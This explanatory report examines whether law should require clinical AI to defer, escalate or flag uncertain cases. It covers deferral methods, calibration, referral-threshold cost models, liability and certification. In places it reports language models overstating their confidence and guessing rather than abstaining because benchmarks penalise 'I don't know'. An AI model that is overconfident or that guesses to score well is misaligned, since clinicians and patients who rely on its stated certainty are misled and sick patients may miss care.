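# Whether regulation is needed to make clinical AI defer, escalate or flag uncertain cases

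## What it means for a medical AI system to defer, escalate or flag uncertainty

Medical AI systems read scans, estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, suggest diagnoses to doctors and talk with patients about their symptoms. Until recently, a clinician nearly always reviewed the output before it affected a patient. Some newer systems act without that review, so their safety depends on whether they identify the cases they should not decide alone and pass them to a person. In *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, an opinion piece for the health news site STAT, Goodman and Morgan (2026) argued that such AI will probably have to be less confident and more cautious. They wrote that developers can train for those qualities, but "without regulatory sticks companies may lack incentives to build them."

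Goodman and Morgan were responding to a change in US policy. Nine days earlier, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had relaxed its guidance on clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians recommendations about a patient. The agency had by then cleared more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical tools, according to Stanford Medicine (2026), and Goodman and Morgan expected many new ones to reach clinics without FDA vetting. They made a technical claim, that developers know how to build cautious systems, and an economic one, that developers may not bother to. They gave no evidence for the economic claim. The technical claim is easier to check and is roughly true, with the important qualification that a system can be cautious about the right patients only if it estimates its own errors well.

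### Deferral, escalation and uncertainty flags

A system *defers* when it declines to decide and leaves the decision to a clinician. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed about 462,000 women at 12 German breast screening sites where radiologists could choose to read scans in an AI-supported viewer. The software classifies a scan only when its confidence is high. It tagged 56.7% of scans as normal. It rated another 1.5% as highly suspicious, and for these it showed an alert only if the radiologist saw nothing wrong. The remaining 42% or so got no label, and radiologists judged them unaided.

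A system *escalates* when it actively sends a patient or case to a clinician or to emergency care. For example, Doctronic's chatbot discusses symptoms with users, suggests diagnoses and sometimes refers them to a telehealth visit with a human physician. Deferral leaves a case with a clinician who already has it, such as a radiologist who sees a scan whether or not the software has labelled it, whereas a chatbot's user may have no clinician until the system sends them to one.

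An *uncertainty flag* marks an output as doubtful, with or without a probability. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, built a model named COMPOSER that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When a patient's data are too unfamiliar or have too many gaps, COMPOSER returns the label "indeterminate". This is a border case because the label replaces the risk score, but the patient stays with the same ward staff, who must interpret the label themselves. Shashikumar and colleagues conceded that it is "not readily obvious" how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one.

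*Handover* is the moment a case passes from AI to a person, and it covers both deferral and escalation. The system can err by keeping a case that needed a clinician (under-escalation) or by handing over one that did not (over-escalation).

How much a missed handover matters depends on how people oversee the system. A human *in* the loop approves each output, while a human *on* the loop monitors the system as it acts by itself, stepping in for some cases. Goodman and Morgan compared the second kind of overseer to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student appears at the office. If the software never sends a case, this overseer has no particular reason to look for it.

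In the German screening programme, radiologists read every scan, including those the software had tagged as normal. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 such scans. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read those scans, the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% higher in the study itself, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower than in the control group. Leaving the confident cases to the software would therefore have reduced detection only slightly. The calculation applies to one product and one narrow task, and the count of 20 excludes any cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

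### Where the estimate of doubt comes from

*OmniMed-Jev* (2026) describes deferral methods as taking a probability and determining whether to act on it. Developers can get that probability, or a substitute for it, in several ways.

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to use the probabilities it computes. A classifier computes a raw score for each possible answer, and a standard formula (exponentiate each score, then divide by the sum) turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of the chosen answer serves as the confidence. Language models do the same for the next word, so on a multiple-choice question a developer can look up the probability of "A" or "B". Free text is harder, because a model may split its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" even when the diagnosis itself is not in doubt. Gao, Myers and colleagues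 (2025) warn in the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* that next-word probability is not pre-test probability, the chance that a patient has a disease before the test result comes back.

A developer can also prompt a language model to state its confidence as a number. This works even when the vendor hides the model's internal probabilities, but the stated number can be very inaccurate. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with internal probabilities on medical questions with the right answer removed. On average, the open model LLaMA-3-8B stated 97% confidence in its chosen answers, while their internal probability was 28%.

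Agreement across repeated answers avoids both problems to a degree. The developer asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the sampling, and counts how often the same answer comes back. In 2023 *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* reported an early medical test, with 41 sampled answers per question from Google's Flan-PaLM. Accuracy on the MedQA exam questions rose as the researchers withheld more of the answers on which the samples disagreed, and reached 82.5% once they withheld 45% of all answers. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, published in late 2025, measured confidence by agreement and found that even the best models it tested, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident on problems where their accuracy was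 low. Disagreement between versions of a system can also signal uncertainty. The method in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) keeps the prompts from successive rounds of learning, pools the prescriptions they produce, and defers when the pool does not concentrate on one choice.

Unlike these methods, which measure doubt about the answer, COMPOSER first checks whether the patient resembles those on whom the model learned. It uses a technique called *conformal prediction*. During development, the builders store two collections of past cases, one septic and one not. For each new reading, the software measures how well the patient's data fit the stored cases. If the fit falls below a preset level, it withholds the risk score and marks the reading as indeterminate. Across more than six million readings, COMPOSER did this for roughly 20% of those from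 patients without sepsis and 8% of those from patients with it. In the intensive care unit of a hospital that had supplied no training data, it raised 85.5% fewer false alarms than an ordinary neural network. Withholding scores could leave sepsis undetected, but in the median cohort only 1.1% of septic patients had all of their septic readings rejected.

A system can run a second automated check on an uncertain case before involving a person. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system for early sepsis prediction* describes a later arrangement at the University of California San Diego, where COMPOSER was already running in two emergency departments. When COMPOSER's score falls in a middle range that predicts little, a language model runs a second check covering 19 conditions, including severe sepsis and illnesses that resemble it.

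Unlike these signals, a separately trained deferral model takes account of the clinician who will receive the case. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes Google's version, CoDoC. For each past case, it needs the diagnostic AI's confidence score, the clinician's reading, and the true result, as established by biopsy or follow-up. From a few hundred such cases, CoDoC learns at which scores the AI is more accurate than the clinician. In practice, it accepts the AI's reading when the score is very low or very high and defers to the clinician in between. On a UK mammography dataset, it cut false positives by 25% without missing any additional cancers, but all the testing used historical records rather than live patients.

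Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trained the diagnostic model and the deferral rule together, with "defer" as one extra answer the model can choose. They reasoned that a model of limited capacity should not use it on patients whom the doctor already diagnoses well. If doctors are excellent on one group and poor on another, the model should specialise in the second group and defer on the first, whereas a model trained alone learns to do passably on everyone. The drawback is that a jointly trained system learns one set of doctors' habits and may work less well elsewhere. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compared joint training with the simpler method of deferring when an uncertainty estimate passes a cut-off, on familiar and unfamiliar data, and found the simpler method promising.

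The word "defer" has more than one meaning in this literature. In *DoC* (2026), a model follows a conversation between a clinician and a patient and at each point either commits to a diagnosis or defers. Deferring here means waiting to hear more rather than handing the case to someone else.

In the crudest method, a developer writes a fixed rule, such as "chest pain goes to emergency care", and the system applies it regardless of the model's confidence. Fixed rules escalate too many cases, because most chest pain is not a heart attack, and they miss dangers that the developer did not anticipate. But they are easier to inspect and test than a learned deferral model, which makes them more appealing to regulators.

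Deferral can make diagnosis more accurate than either physicians or AI working alone. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, from 2023, tested this on chest X-rays, which the physicians and the AI checked for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. Physicians alone were right 80.8% of the time and the AI alone 84.7%. When the AI read first and deferred to physicians if unsure, accuracy was 86.9%, and the AI decided up to 79% of cases itself. When physicians read first and passed their uncertain cases to the AI, accuracy was only 82.4%. The confidence intervals overlap, so this ranking is tentative.

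### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right. Of all the answers that a well-calibrated system gives with 90% confidence, nine in ten are correct, and the same holds at every other level. The usual yardstick is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

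ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

A perfect expected calibration error (ECE) of zero is not enough for handover, because a system's confidence also has to vary with how likely it is to be right in each case. A system that reports 90% confidence on every question and gets 90% of them right has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't show which tenth of its answers to check.

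A more accurate model is not always better calibrated. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, put 2,000 medical exam questions to six models and asked each for a confidence score from 0 to 100. Google's Gemini 2.5 was second in accuracy, at 90.4%, but fifth in calibration, with an expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.094. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly less accurate, at 88.6%, but had the best calibration, at 0.060. GPT-5 did well on both. Calibration varied more between medical specialties than between the best models. Average ECE ranged from 0.041 in the best-calibrated specialty to 0.141 in the worst, so a product's overall figure can hide a specialty in which its confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy.

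Overconfidence is more dangerous than underconfidence because the system hands over only the cases it rates as doubtful. The more confident it is in a wrong answer, the less likely it is to pass that case on. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification* (Lechuga López, 2026) found this problem in models that identify conditions from intensive care data. The models assigned high uncertainty to correct predictions and low uncertainty to wrong ones, particularly for conditions that were rare in the data. Sending the uncertain cases to experts therefore removed correct predictions and left wrong ones, so performance on the remaining cases got substantially worse. The models had still scored well on standard accuracy measures.

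Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested whether warnings would make models more cautious. They added warnings to 500 exam questions, the most explicit of which said that the information might be insufficient for a certain diagnosis, but the models' confidence hardly changed. The researchers then replaced the right answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose that option 38% of the time and GPT-5 only 19%. The test is a little unfair because the questions still contained all their information, so choosing the next-best answer might be reasonable. However, GPT-5's average confidence fell from 81% to 69%, and roughly three-quarters of its wrong answers came with a stated confidence of 80% or less. A developer could have caught most of the errors by setting a cut-off at that level. The same cut-off would also have sent many correct answers to a doctor on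 ordinary questions, where GPT-5's average confidence was barely above 80%.

### The referral threshold

Where to put the cut-off is a question about costs. Let *p* be the chance that the AI gets a case wrong and *q* the chance that the clinician would. Let *L* be the harm that an error does, in dollars, and *R* the cost of a referral: the clinician's time, the patient's delay and travel. If the system keeps the case, the expected cost is *pL*. If it hands the case over, somebody pays *R* for certain, and the clinician may still err, which adds *qL*. Handing over is the better choice when

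*pL* > *R* + *qL*, which is the same as *p* > *q* + *R*/*L*.

The right-hand side is the *referral threshold*, the estimated chance of error above which the system should hand the case over.

The formula is a simple version of results in the technical literature. Mozannar and Sontag proved that when referral carries no added penalty, the best rule defers whenever the model's expected error is higher than the expert's. Their framework also allows a penalty for consulting the expert. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the penalty for deferring as a multiple of the expert's error plus a fixed amount, which has the same form as *qL* + *R*. Under an older rule, from 1970, deferral carries a constant penalty *c*, and the system answers only when it is at least 1 − *c* confident.

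An invented example shows the sizes involved. Suppose an error does $20,000 of harm, a referral costs $60, and clinicians err in 1% of cases. The threshold is 1% + 60/20,000, or 1.3%. Now take 1,000 patients in three risk groups:

| Patients | AI's chance of error | Cost if the AI keeps them | Cost if it refers them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.5% | $80,000 | $208,000 |
| 150 | 3% | $90,000 | $39,000 |
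| 50 | 15% | $150,000 | $13,000 |

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, letting the AI keep every case costs $320,000, and referring every case costs $260,000. Referring only the 200 patients above the threshold costs $132,000, of which $52,000 is for the referrals and $80,000 is for errors among the 800 patients the AI keeps.

The threshold changes with its inputs. If clinics are full and a referral costs $600 in delay and displaced appointments, the threshold rises to 4%, and the 150 patients at 3% should stay with the AI. If the harm of an error is enormous, *R*/*L* approaches zero and the AI should hand over whenever the clinician is more likely to be right. *q* usually varies between patients too, because cases that are hard for the software are often hard for doctors. Boie and colleagues make the general point that no single threshold suits every use. A developer who bears only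 part of *L* or *R* would also choose a different threshold from the one that is best for patients.

Suppose that, because of poor calibration, the system mistakes the 50 riskiest of the same 1,000 patients for safe ones, and 50 safe patients for risky ones. It still refers 200 people, so counting referrals would not reveal the problem. But the total cost rises from $132,000 to $277,000, because the patients with a 15% chance of error never reach a doctor. Real systems may well be this far off. The threshold in the example is 1.3%, while the best-calibrated model that Boie and colleagues tested had an average gap of six percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The gap may be narrower among the most confident answers, which are the ones that matter here, but a developer would have to measure it there before relying on such a small threshold.

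### Who holds the levers

Product requirements, audits, liability and certification could each push developers towards more careful handover. In the United States, the FDA sets requirements for software that counts as a medical device, although Stanford Medicine reads the recent loosening of these requirements as a shift of responsibility to developers and health systems. The FDA can inspect manufacturers, and hospitals and private accreditors can audit the tools in use. State courts handle most liability claims, and insurers price the risk. Certification is split between the FDA, which authorises devices for sale, and state boards, which license the people who practise medicine. In the European Union, product requirements come from medical device legislation and the AI Act, whose rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's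 *AI Act* (2025), as updated in October 2026. The device rules are also being revised, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Notified bodies, which are independent testing organisations designated by member states, audit the makers of all but the lowest-risk devices and issue the certificates those makers need to sell them. National authorities police products already on the market. National courts hear liability claims under product liability law harmonised by an EU directive, and each member state licenses its own doctors.

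## The case that developers will not build enough caution unless the law requires it

In the example of 1,000 patients, the arrangement with the smallest total loss depends on a threshold set by someone who counts every loss, including harm to patients. A company that sells the system has reason to count only the losses it will have to pay for. Goodman and Morgan made this argument in one sentence about "regulatory sticks". Physician and consumer groups have since made other parts of the argument, usually while arguing for something broader.

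### What the advocates want

A US rule obliges developers of certified health-record software to disclose 31 facts about each AI tool they supply, including details of its training data, outside validation and performance. Developers must also identify and reduce the tool's risks. In January 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed a new rule, HTI-5, that would drop both requirements. Michael Craige, who runs a company called Precoh, criticised the proposal that August in *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, published in The Regulatory Review. He argued that hospital purchasing and compliance staff need the disclosures to compare vendors, and that without them each hospital must investigate every product itself. He would leave the cost of compliance with "the developer who controls the model, where it belongs."

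In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to Utah's Medical Licensing Board about a state pilot in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions. It asked the board to oppose any move to let the AI renew prescriptions without a doctor's sign-off until there is "clear, independently validated evidence" that this is safe. A month later, Public Citizen (2026) and ten other groups, including unions and the National Association of Social Workers, wrote to the Federation of State Medical Boards. They warned that physician supervision can become rubber-stamping where administrators put speed and labour savings first. They wanted a licensed clinician to review the patient's circumstances and take responsibility for every renewal, diagnosis and treatment recommendation.

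The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, has come closest to asking for a legal duty to escalate. According to Medical Economics, it asked Congress to make chatbots detect signs of suicidal thinking and hand those users off to appropriate help.

Doctors' groups have a stake in this because autonomous AI could take over some of their members' work. Their letters also contain little evidence about how developers behave. The case for regulation therefore depends mainly on whether its economic reasoning is sound.

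### Who pays for a handover, and who pays for a missed one

Doctronic's pitch shows why handing a case to a doctor is expensive for a developer. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fortune (2026) that a patient can go from opening the chat to having a prescription waiting at the pharmacy in under 30 minutes. He told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company was also talking to health systems about relieving physicians of "low-value" administrative work. Each case the software passes to a doctor makes a patient wait and returns some of that work to a physician. The developer may have to pay for the doctor's time and may lose impatient customers.

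When the software handles a case it should have escalated, any injury is to the patient, and a clinician may be sued for it. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a tool that screens for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarises a commentary by the health law professor Michelle Mello, reports that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for its system.

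Such a disclaimer may not survive a lawsuit. Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled whether the company behind an AI prescriber is responsible for its mistakes, mostly because nobody has asked them to rule on it. Doctronic says it carries malpractice insurance for its AI. So a developer's share of the harm can be very small, but nobody has measured what it usually is.

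### The developer's threshold

Call that share *s*. As before, *p* is the AI's chance of error, *L* the harm from an error and *R* the cost of a referral. Suppose that the developer pays *R* for each handover and bears none of the harm if the clinician then makes a mistake. Keeping the case costs the developer *spL* on average, and handing it over costs *R*. The developer does better by handing over only when

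*spL* > *R*, which is the same as *p* > *R*/(*sL*).

Using the earlier figures of $60 for a referral and $20,000 for an error, a developer that bears the full cost of errors saves money by referring any patient whose chance of error is above 60/20,000, or 0.3%. If it bears only 5% of that cost, the threshold rises to 60/(0.05 × 20,000), or 6%, and it no longer refers the 150 patients with a 3% chance of error.

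| Threshold | Patients referred | Expected errors | Developer's cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3%, counting everyone's costs | 200 | 6 | $16,000 | $132,000 |
| 6%, counting the developer's costs | 50 | 9 | $11,500 | $183,000 |

The developer saves $4,500 by using the higher threshold, and everyone else loses $55,500. This can happen without anyone at the company being reckless, because a product manager who compares the clinicians' bills with the expected legal costs, as in ordinary budgeting, will choose 6%.

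The result is sensitive to *s*, and the 5% is invented. If *s* were below 2%, the developer would refer nobody, and the total cost would reach $320,000. If *s* were just above 10%, it would refer the same 200 patients as someone who counted all the costs. The result also depends on what a referral costs the developer. If one referral in ten drives away a customer worth $300, the average cost rises from $60 to $90, and the developer's threshold rises to 9%.

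The physicians' demand for a doctor in every decision makes most sense for systems whose calibration nobody has checked. Referring all 1,000 patients costs $260,000, which is more than leaving the threshold to the developer costs when the system correctly identifies the risky patients. But in the earlier variation, where the system classified the 50 riskiest patients as safe, the total was $277,000, so reviewing every case would have been cheaper.

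### Why buyers do not correct the problem

Supporters of regulation argue that buyers don't pay for careful handover because they can't recognise it. If they could, there would be plenty of room for a price that suits both sides, since in the example careful handover costs the developer $4.50 more per patient and is worth $55.50 per patient to everyone else.

The difference between the two thresholds is hard to detect in ordinary performance figures. With careful handover, 99.4% of patients get the right decision, compared with 99.1% at the developer's preferred threshold. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, a hospital would have to follow about 13,000 patients on each product and establish the true outcome for all of them. It could not rely on referral counts instead, as the earlier example showed.

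Writing about Utah, the American College of Physicians said that high rates of agreement between the AI and reviewing physicians do not establish that the system is safe to use alone, and that an evaluation should also check whether it misses clinically significant problems. A system can agree with doctors on hundreds of routine renewals and still fail on the few that need attention.

Hospitals are more expert buyers than patients, but they have little evidence by which to judge AI devices. Craige reported that randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of the AI devices the FDA had authorised, and that most of the public summaries manufacturers file for the FDA's most common clearance route lack details of study design and sample size. Some hospitals cannot fill this gap after purchase either. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the American Hospital Association has told the FDA that shortages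 of infrastructure and resources make it hard to monitor AI devices in use.

The disclosures Craige wants to keep would only partly help. They include performance measures and a warning about uses outside the tool's intended scope, but none specifically covers how often the tool hands cases over or how well it chooses which cases to hand over.

### Could a cautious firm advertise its caution?

A careful developer could advertise that its product handles uncertain cases cautiously and charge more for it, but careless rivals can make the same claim for free. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the market for used cars. When buyers cannot tell good products from bad, they pay a price that reflects average quality, and sellers of better products lose out. Here, a firm that spends the additional $4.50 per patient would get the same price as one that doesn't.

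Public Citizen and its co-signatories wrote that systems advertised as "physician supervised" may in practice encourage doctors to defer to the software, and that terms such as "AI doctor" may lead patients to think the product has a physician's licence and duties. Patients also have difficulty rewarding caution after the fact, because someone whom a chatbot sends to a clinic notices the delay and the bill but usually cannot tell whether the chatbot's own answer would have been wrong.

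Advertising works better when it commits the firm to something a careless competitor could not afford. A developer could promise to pay for all harm caused by errors in the cases its system handles without referring them to a clinician. In the example, this would cost the careful firm $80 per patient and the careless one $170, so the careless firm could not match the offer at the same price. Independent test results could also distinguish careful firms from careless ones if the tester chose the cases and published the failures.

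So the objection is right in principle, but whether it succeeds depends on what firms will commit to. Doctronic's insurance policy is a step towards such a commitment, but the disclaimer in its terms of service weakens it. Independent results are also missing. According to Stanford Law School's summary, the Utah pilot included no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing the findings of Doctronic's own evaluation.

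### Tests that reward guessing

Another incentive arises earlier, when developers build the general-purpose language models that many medical products use. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argued that models guess when uncertain partly because developers tune them to do well on tests that penalise expressing doubt. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. Under ordinary grading, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

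Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in each question, then give one point for a correct answer, zero for "I don't know", and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If a model's confidence is *c*, its expected score for answering is *c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only when *c* is greater than *t*.

This amounts to a referral threshold of 1 − *t*, because the model should decline whenever its chance of error exceeds that level. Ordinary grading sets *t* at zero, so the referral threshold is 100%. The strictest value of *t* that Kalai and colleagues suggested as a natural choice was 90%, which deducts nine points for each wrong answer. A test would have to deduct about 76 points for each wrong answer to teach a model the 1.3% referral threshold from the medical example.

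Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on four leading models with 4,326 factual questions in a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and withheld the answer if they did not. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to about 14%, but its accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%. Anyone who ranked models by accuracy would have rejected the change. When the researchers told the models the scoring rule for errors and abstentions, the same kind of double-checking raised the scores of all four.

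The gap is not mainly technical. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without severely damaging performance, particularly in larger models. This supports Goodman and Morgan's claim that developers can train for caution. Yet *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), published a year after the first paper by Kalai and colleagues, examined four dominant benchmarks and found that none rewarded declining to answer.

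Developers do not always follow the leaderboards, which weakens this part of the case. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored slightly lower on accuracy than the company's earlier o4-mini on the same set of factual questions. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, while o4-mini got more than three-quarters of its answers wrong. No law required OpenAI to release the more cautious model. Anthropic has also reported a "net score" for Claude Opus 4.6 that deducts a point for each wrong answer.

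Medical tests also differ from the general ones in that some assess whether a model abstains or escalates. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), Machcha, Yerra and colleagues complained that evaluation "overwhelmingly prioritizes accuracy", and built a medical test that gives models an explicit option to abstain. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) lists HealthBench, in which physicians' marking criteria for 5,000 health conversations include emergency referral, and PatientAgentBench, in which a model must choose whether to gather information, act or escalate. But PatientAgentBench does not weight mistakes by how serious they are, so even this test would not show whether a developer had set its threshold at 1.3% or 6%.

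### What would defeat the argument

The argument holds only if developers bear little of the harm, handovers cost them money, and buyers cannot judge the result. Any of these conditions could be false for a particular product.

A developer's share of the harm includes court awards, sales lost after a publicised death, and higher insurance premiums. In the example, a combined share of just over 10% is enough. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies bear responsibility for what their AI systems do. The defence that worked in Alabama also applies poorly to autonomous products, because no doctor makes the final decision. The AMA wants to go further, with laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance. But too large a share of the harm would push developers to refer patients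 unnecessarily.

Handing a case to a clinician does not always cost the developer money. Under a flat licence fee, the hospital may pay for the clinician's time, in which case the developer has much less reason to avoid referrals. A company that earns a fee when its chatbot sends users to its own telehealth doctors profits from over-escalation, and a rule demanding more escalation would make that worse. The argument that developers will build too little caution is strongest for products sold on the promise that no doctor will be needed.

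If the only problem is that buyers lack information, the remedy can be lighter than a rule about product design. A law could require developers to publish how their systems perform on a standard set of cases that ought to go to a clinician, and let buyers decide how much caution to pay for. Craige proposes something similar for performance data generally. This would still be regulation, but the government would not have to choose a threshold. It would fail if buyers, like developers, bore too little of the harm to care.

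Any stricter rule would require regulators to have data that buyers cannot get. Goodman and Morgan expect much of the necessary data to be outside traditional clinical settings, where researchers can get it only if companies volunteer it. A regulator could compel companies to disclose it, which no hospital can do. But Goodman and Morgan also suggest that companies have a commercial reason to share their data voluntarily. Without independent research, they wrote, AI health companies could end up like the robotaxi company Waymo, "probably safer overall, but struggling to gain public trust." If they are right, developers have more to gain from proving their caution than is assumed in the argument for regulation.

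## The case that buyers already reward caution and that mandates would cost patients

Opponents of new rules go further than Goodman and Morgan and claim that buyers already reward caution. Many also claim that mandatory handover would hurt patients. Either claim could be true without the other. A badly drawn mandate might do harm even if hospitals are poor judges of caution, and a mandate might be harmless but pointless if hospitals already insist on caution.

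### Hospitals and insurers as buyers

A large hospital group buys AI tools repeatedly, employs people to assess them and can refuse to renew a contract. It also has reasons to fear errors. Coleman and Pencina (2025) wrote in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a proposal for the US think tank Paragon Health Institute, that hospitals share manufacturers' worries about liability. They thought manufacturers had a strong motive to avoid failures that bring lawsuits and damage reputations. An AI company's reputation may be especially fragile. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel said in an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that people are "more forgiving of death by human than death by machine."

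Some vendors advertise caution, and many of them sell a design in which a physician reviews every output, presenting it as the safe and responsible choice, according to Physicians Practice (2026). Doctors like the idea. In a survey by the physician network Sermo, reported in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 99% said that physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. But a vendor can promise review at little cost to itself when the hospital pays for the doctor's time. The hospital also can't tell from this promise whether the software can identify its own uncertain cases, which is what matters once nobody reviews every output.

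A hospital would have to measure that quality to reward it. Former FDA commissioner Robert Califf has warned that no US health system can currently validate an AI algorithm once it is in use, according to Stanford Medicine (2025). This is probably too sweeping, since the University of California San Diego has tested sepsis software in its own emergency departments. But few hospitals have comparable research staff, and even a well-equipped one would struggle to follow the roughly 13,000 patients per product required in the earlier example.

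Insurers have a more balanced interest than most buyers, because they pay both for needless visits when the software over-escalates and for late treatment when it misses a disease. But they do not bear the patient's suffering, and the patient may have changed insurers before the bill for late treatment arrives. Insurers have so far had little chance to influence autonomous products, because US reimbursement has no category for care delivered without a clinician, as epocrates, a reference service for doctors, noted.

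### Private certification

If individual hospitals cannot judge AI products, they could pool their expertise through a private standard-setter. The Joint Commission (2025), which accredits US hospitals, announced a partnership in June 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-founded nonprofit. They promised best practices that would reach more than 80% of US healthcare organisations. Their first guidance, released in September, included local validation and monitoring, according to AHA's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance in partnership with Coalition for Health* (2025).

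In 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate, Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare. There was some demand for it. An executive at the hospital group Baptist Health called it "long-awaited" in 24x7's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification*. That July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced that it was the first U.S. health system to earn it. The network told patients that it keeps physicians, nurses and other staff involved in their care.

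The certificate covers how a hospital governs AI, manages data, reduces bias, monitors performance and trains its staff. As the law firm Hooper Lundy pointed out, it does not cover individual AI products or how the hospital uses them. A certified hospital could therefore buy a product that refers the wrong patients to clinicians. Developers can obtain certificates too, but these may have the same gap. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* reports that the company's processes meet ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. A company can manage its processes well and still choose a referral threshold that serves its own interests.

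Certification could influence products indirectly. If enough certified hospitals asked vendors for local evidence of missed handovers, vendors would have a reason to collect it. The first certificate is only a few months old, so it is too early to tell whether this will happen. The Joint Commission's ordinary accreditation is an imperfect precedent for a purely private solution because it has legal backing that the AI certificate lacks. Hospitals value accreditation partly because Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, accepts it as proof that they meet government safety conditions.

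### Companies that earn money from referrals

People who use a symptom chatbot at home have no procurement department to protect them, so the market argument for these products depends more on reputation. Reputation works best when failures are visible. If a chatbot reassures someone who has cancer and a doctor finds it six months later, the patient and the doctor may not connect the diagnosis to the chatbot's advice.

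Some consumer companies, such as Doctronic with its telehealth visits, have a financial reason to hand cases over anyway. Without referral income, a developer's threshold is *R*/(*sL*), as before, where *s* is its share of the harm. If it collects a fee *F* for each referral, the threshold falls to

(*R* − *F*)/(*sL*).

With the earlier figures, a $40 fee lowers the company's referral threshold from 6% to 2%. The company then refers the same 200 of the 1,000 patients that someone counting everybody's costs would refer. But a fee above $55 lowers the threshold below 0.5%, and the company refers all 1,000. The total cost is then $260,000, compared with $183,000 when the company earned no fee and referred too few. Referral income can correct the bias against handovers, but only within a range of fees that companies have no particular reason to aim for.

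Language models may recommend too much care even without a fee for doing so. Across 200 cases, the tests and referrals they suggested cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians suggested (Xi, 2026, *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*). This is evidence against the assumption that unregulated AI will always refer too few patients, and it strengthens the worry that a crude mandate would add unnecessary visits. However, the cost figure doesn't show whether the models referred the right patients, because a system can send many healthy people to clinics and still miss some of the sick ones.

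### The case against mandatory review

The most prominent statement of the second claim, that mandates do harm, is "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?", published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026. Emanuel wrote it with Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the University of Pennsylvania, and the investors and entrepreneurs Vinod and Neal Khosla. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) noted that Vinod Khosla has investments in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a virtual primary care company that Neal Khosla runs. Both Khoslas could therefore profit if regulators accepted the argument.

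The four authors argued that AI is already better than doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests and recommending treatment, and at managing some chronic diseases. They predicted that autonomous AI would be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. They also argued that having a doctor oversee the AI to catch its mistakes would probably make care worse.

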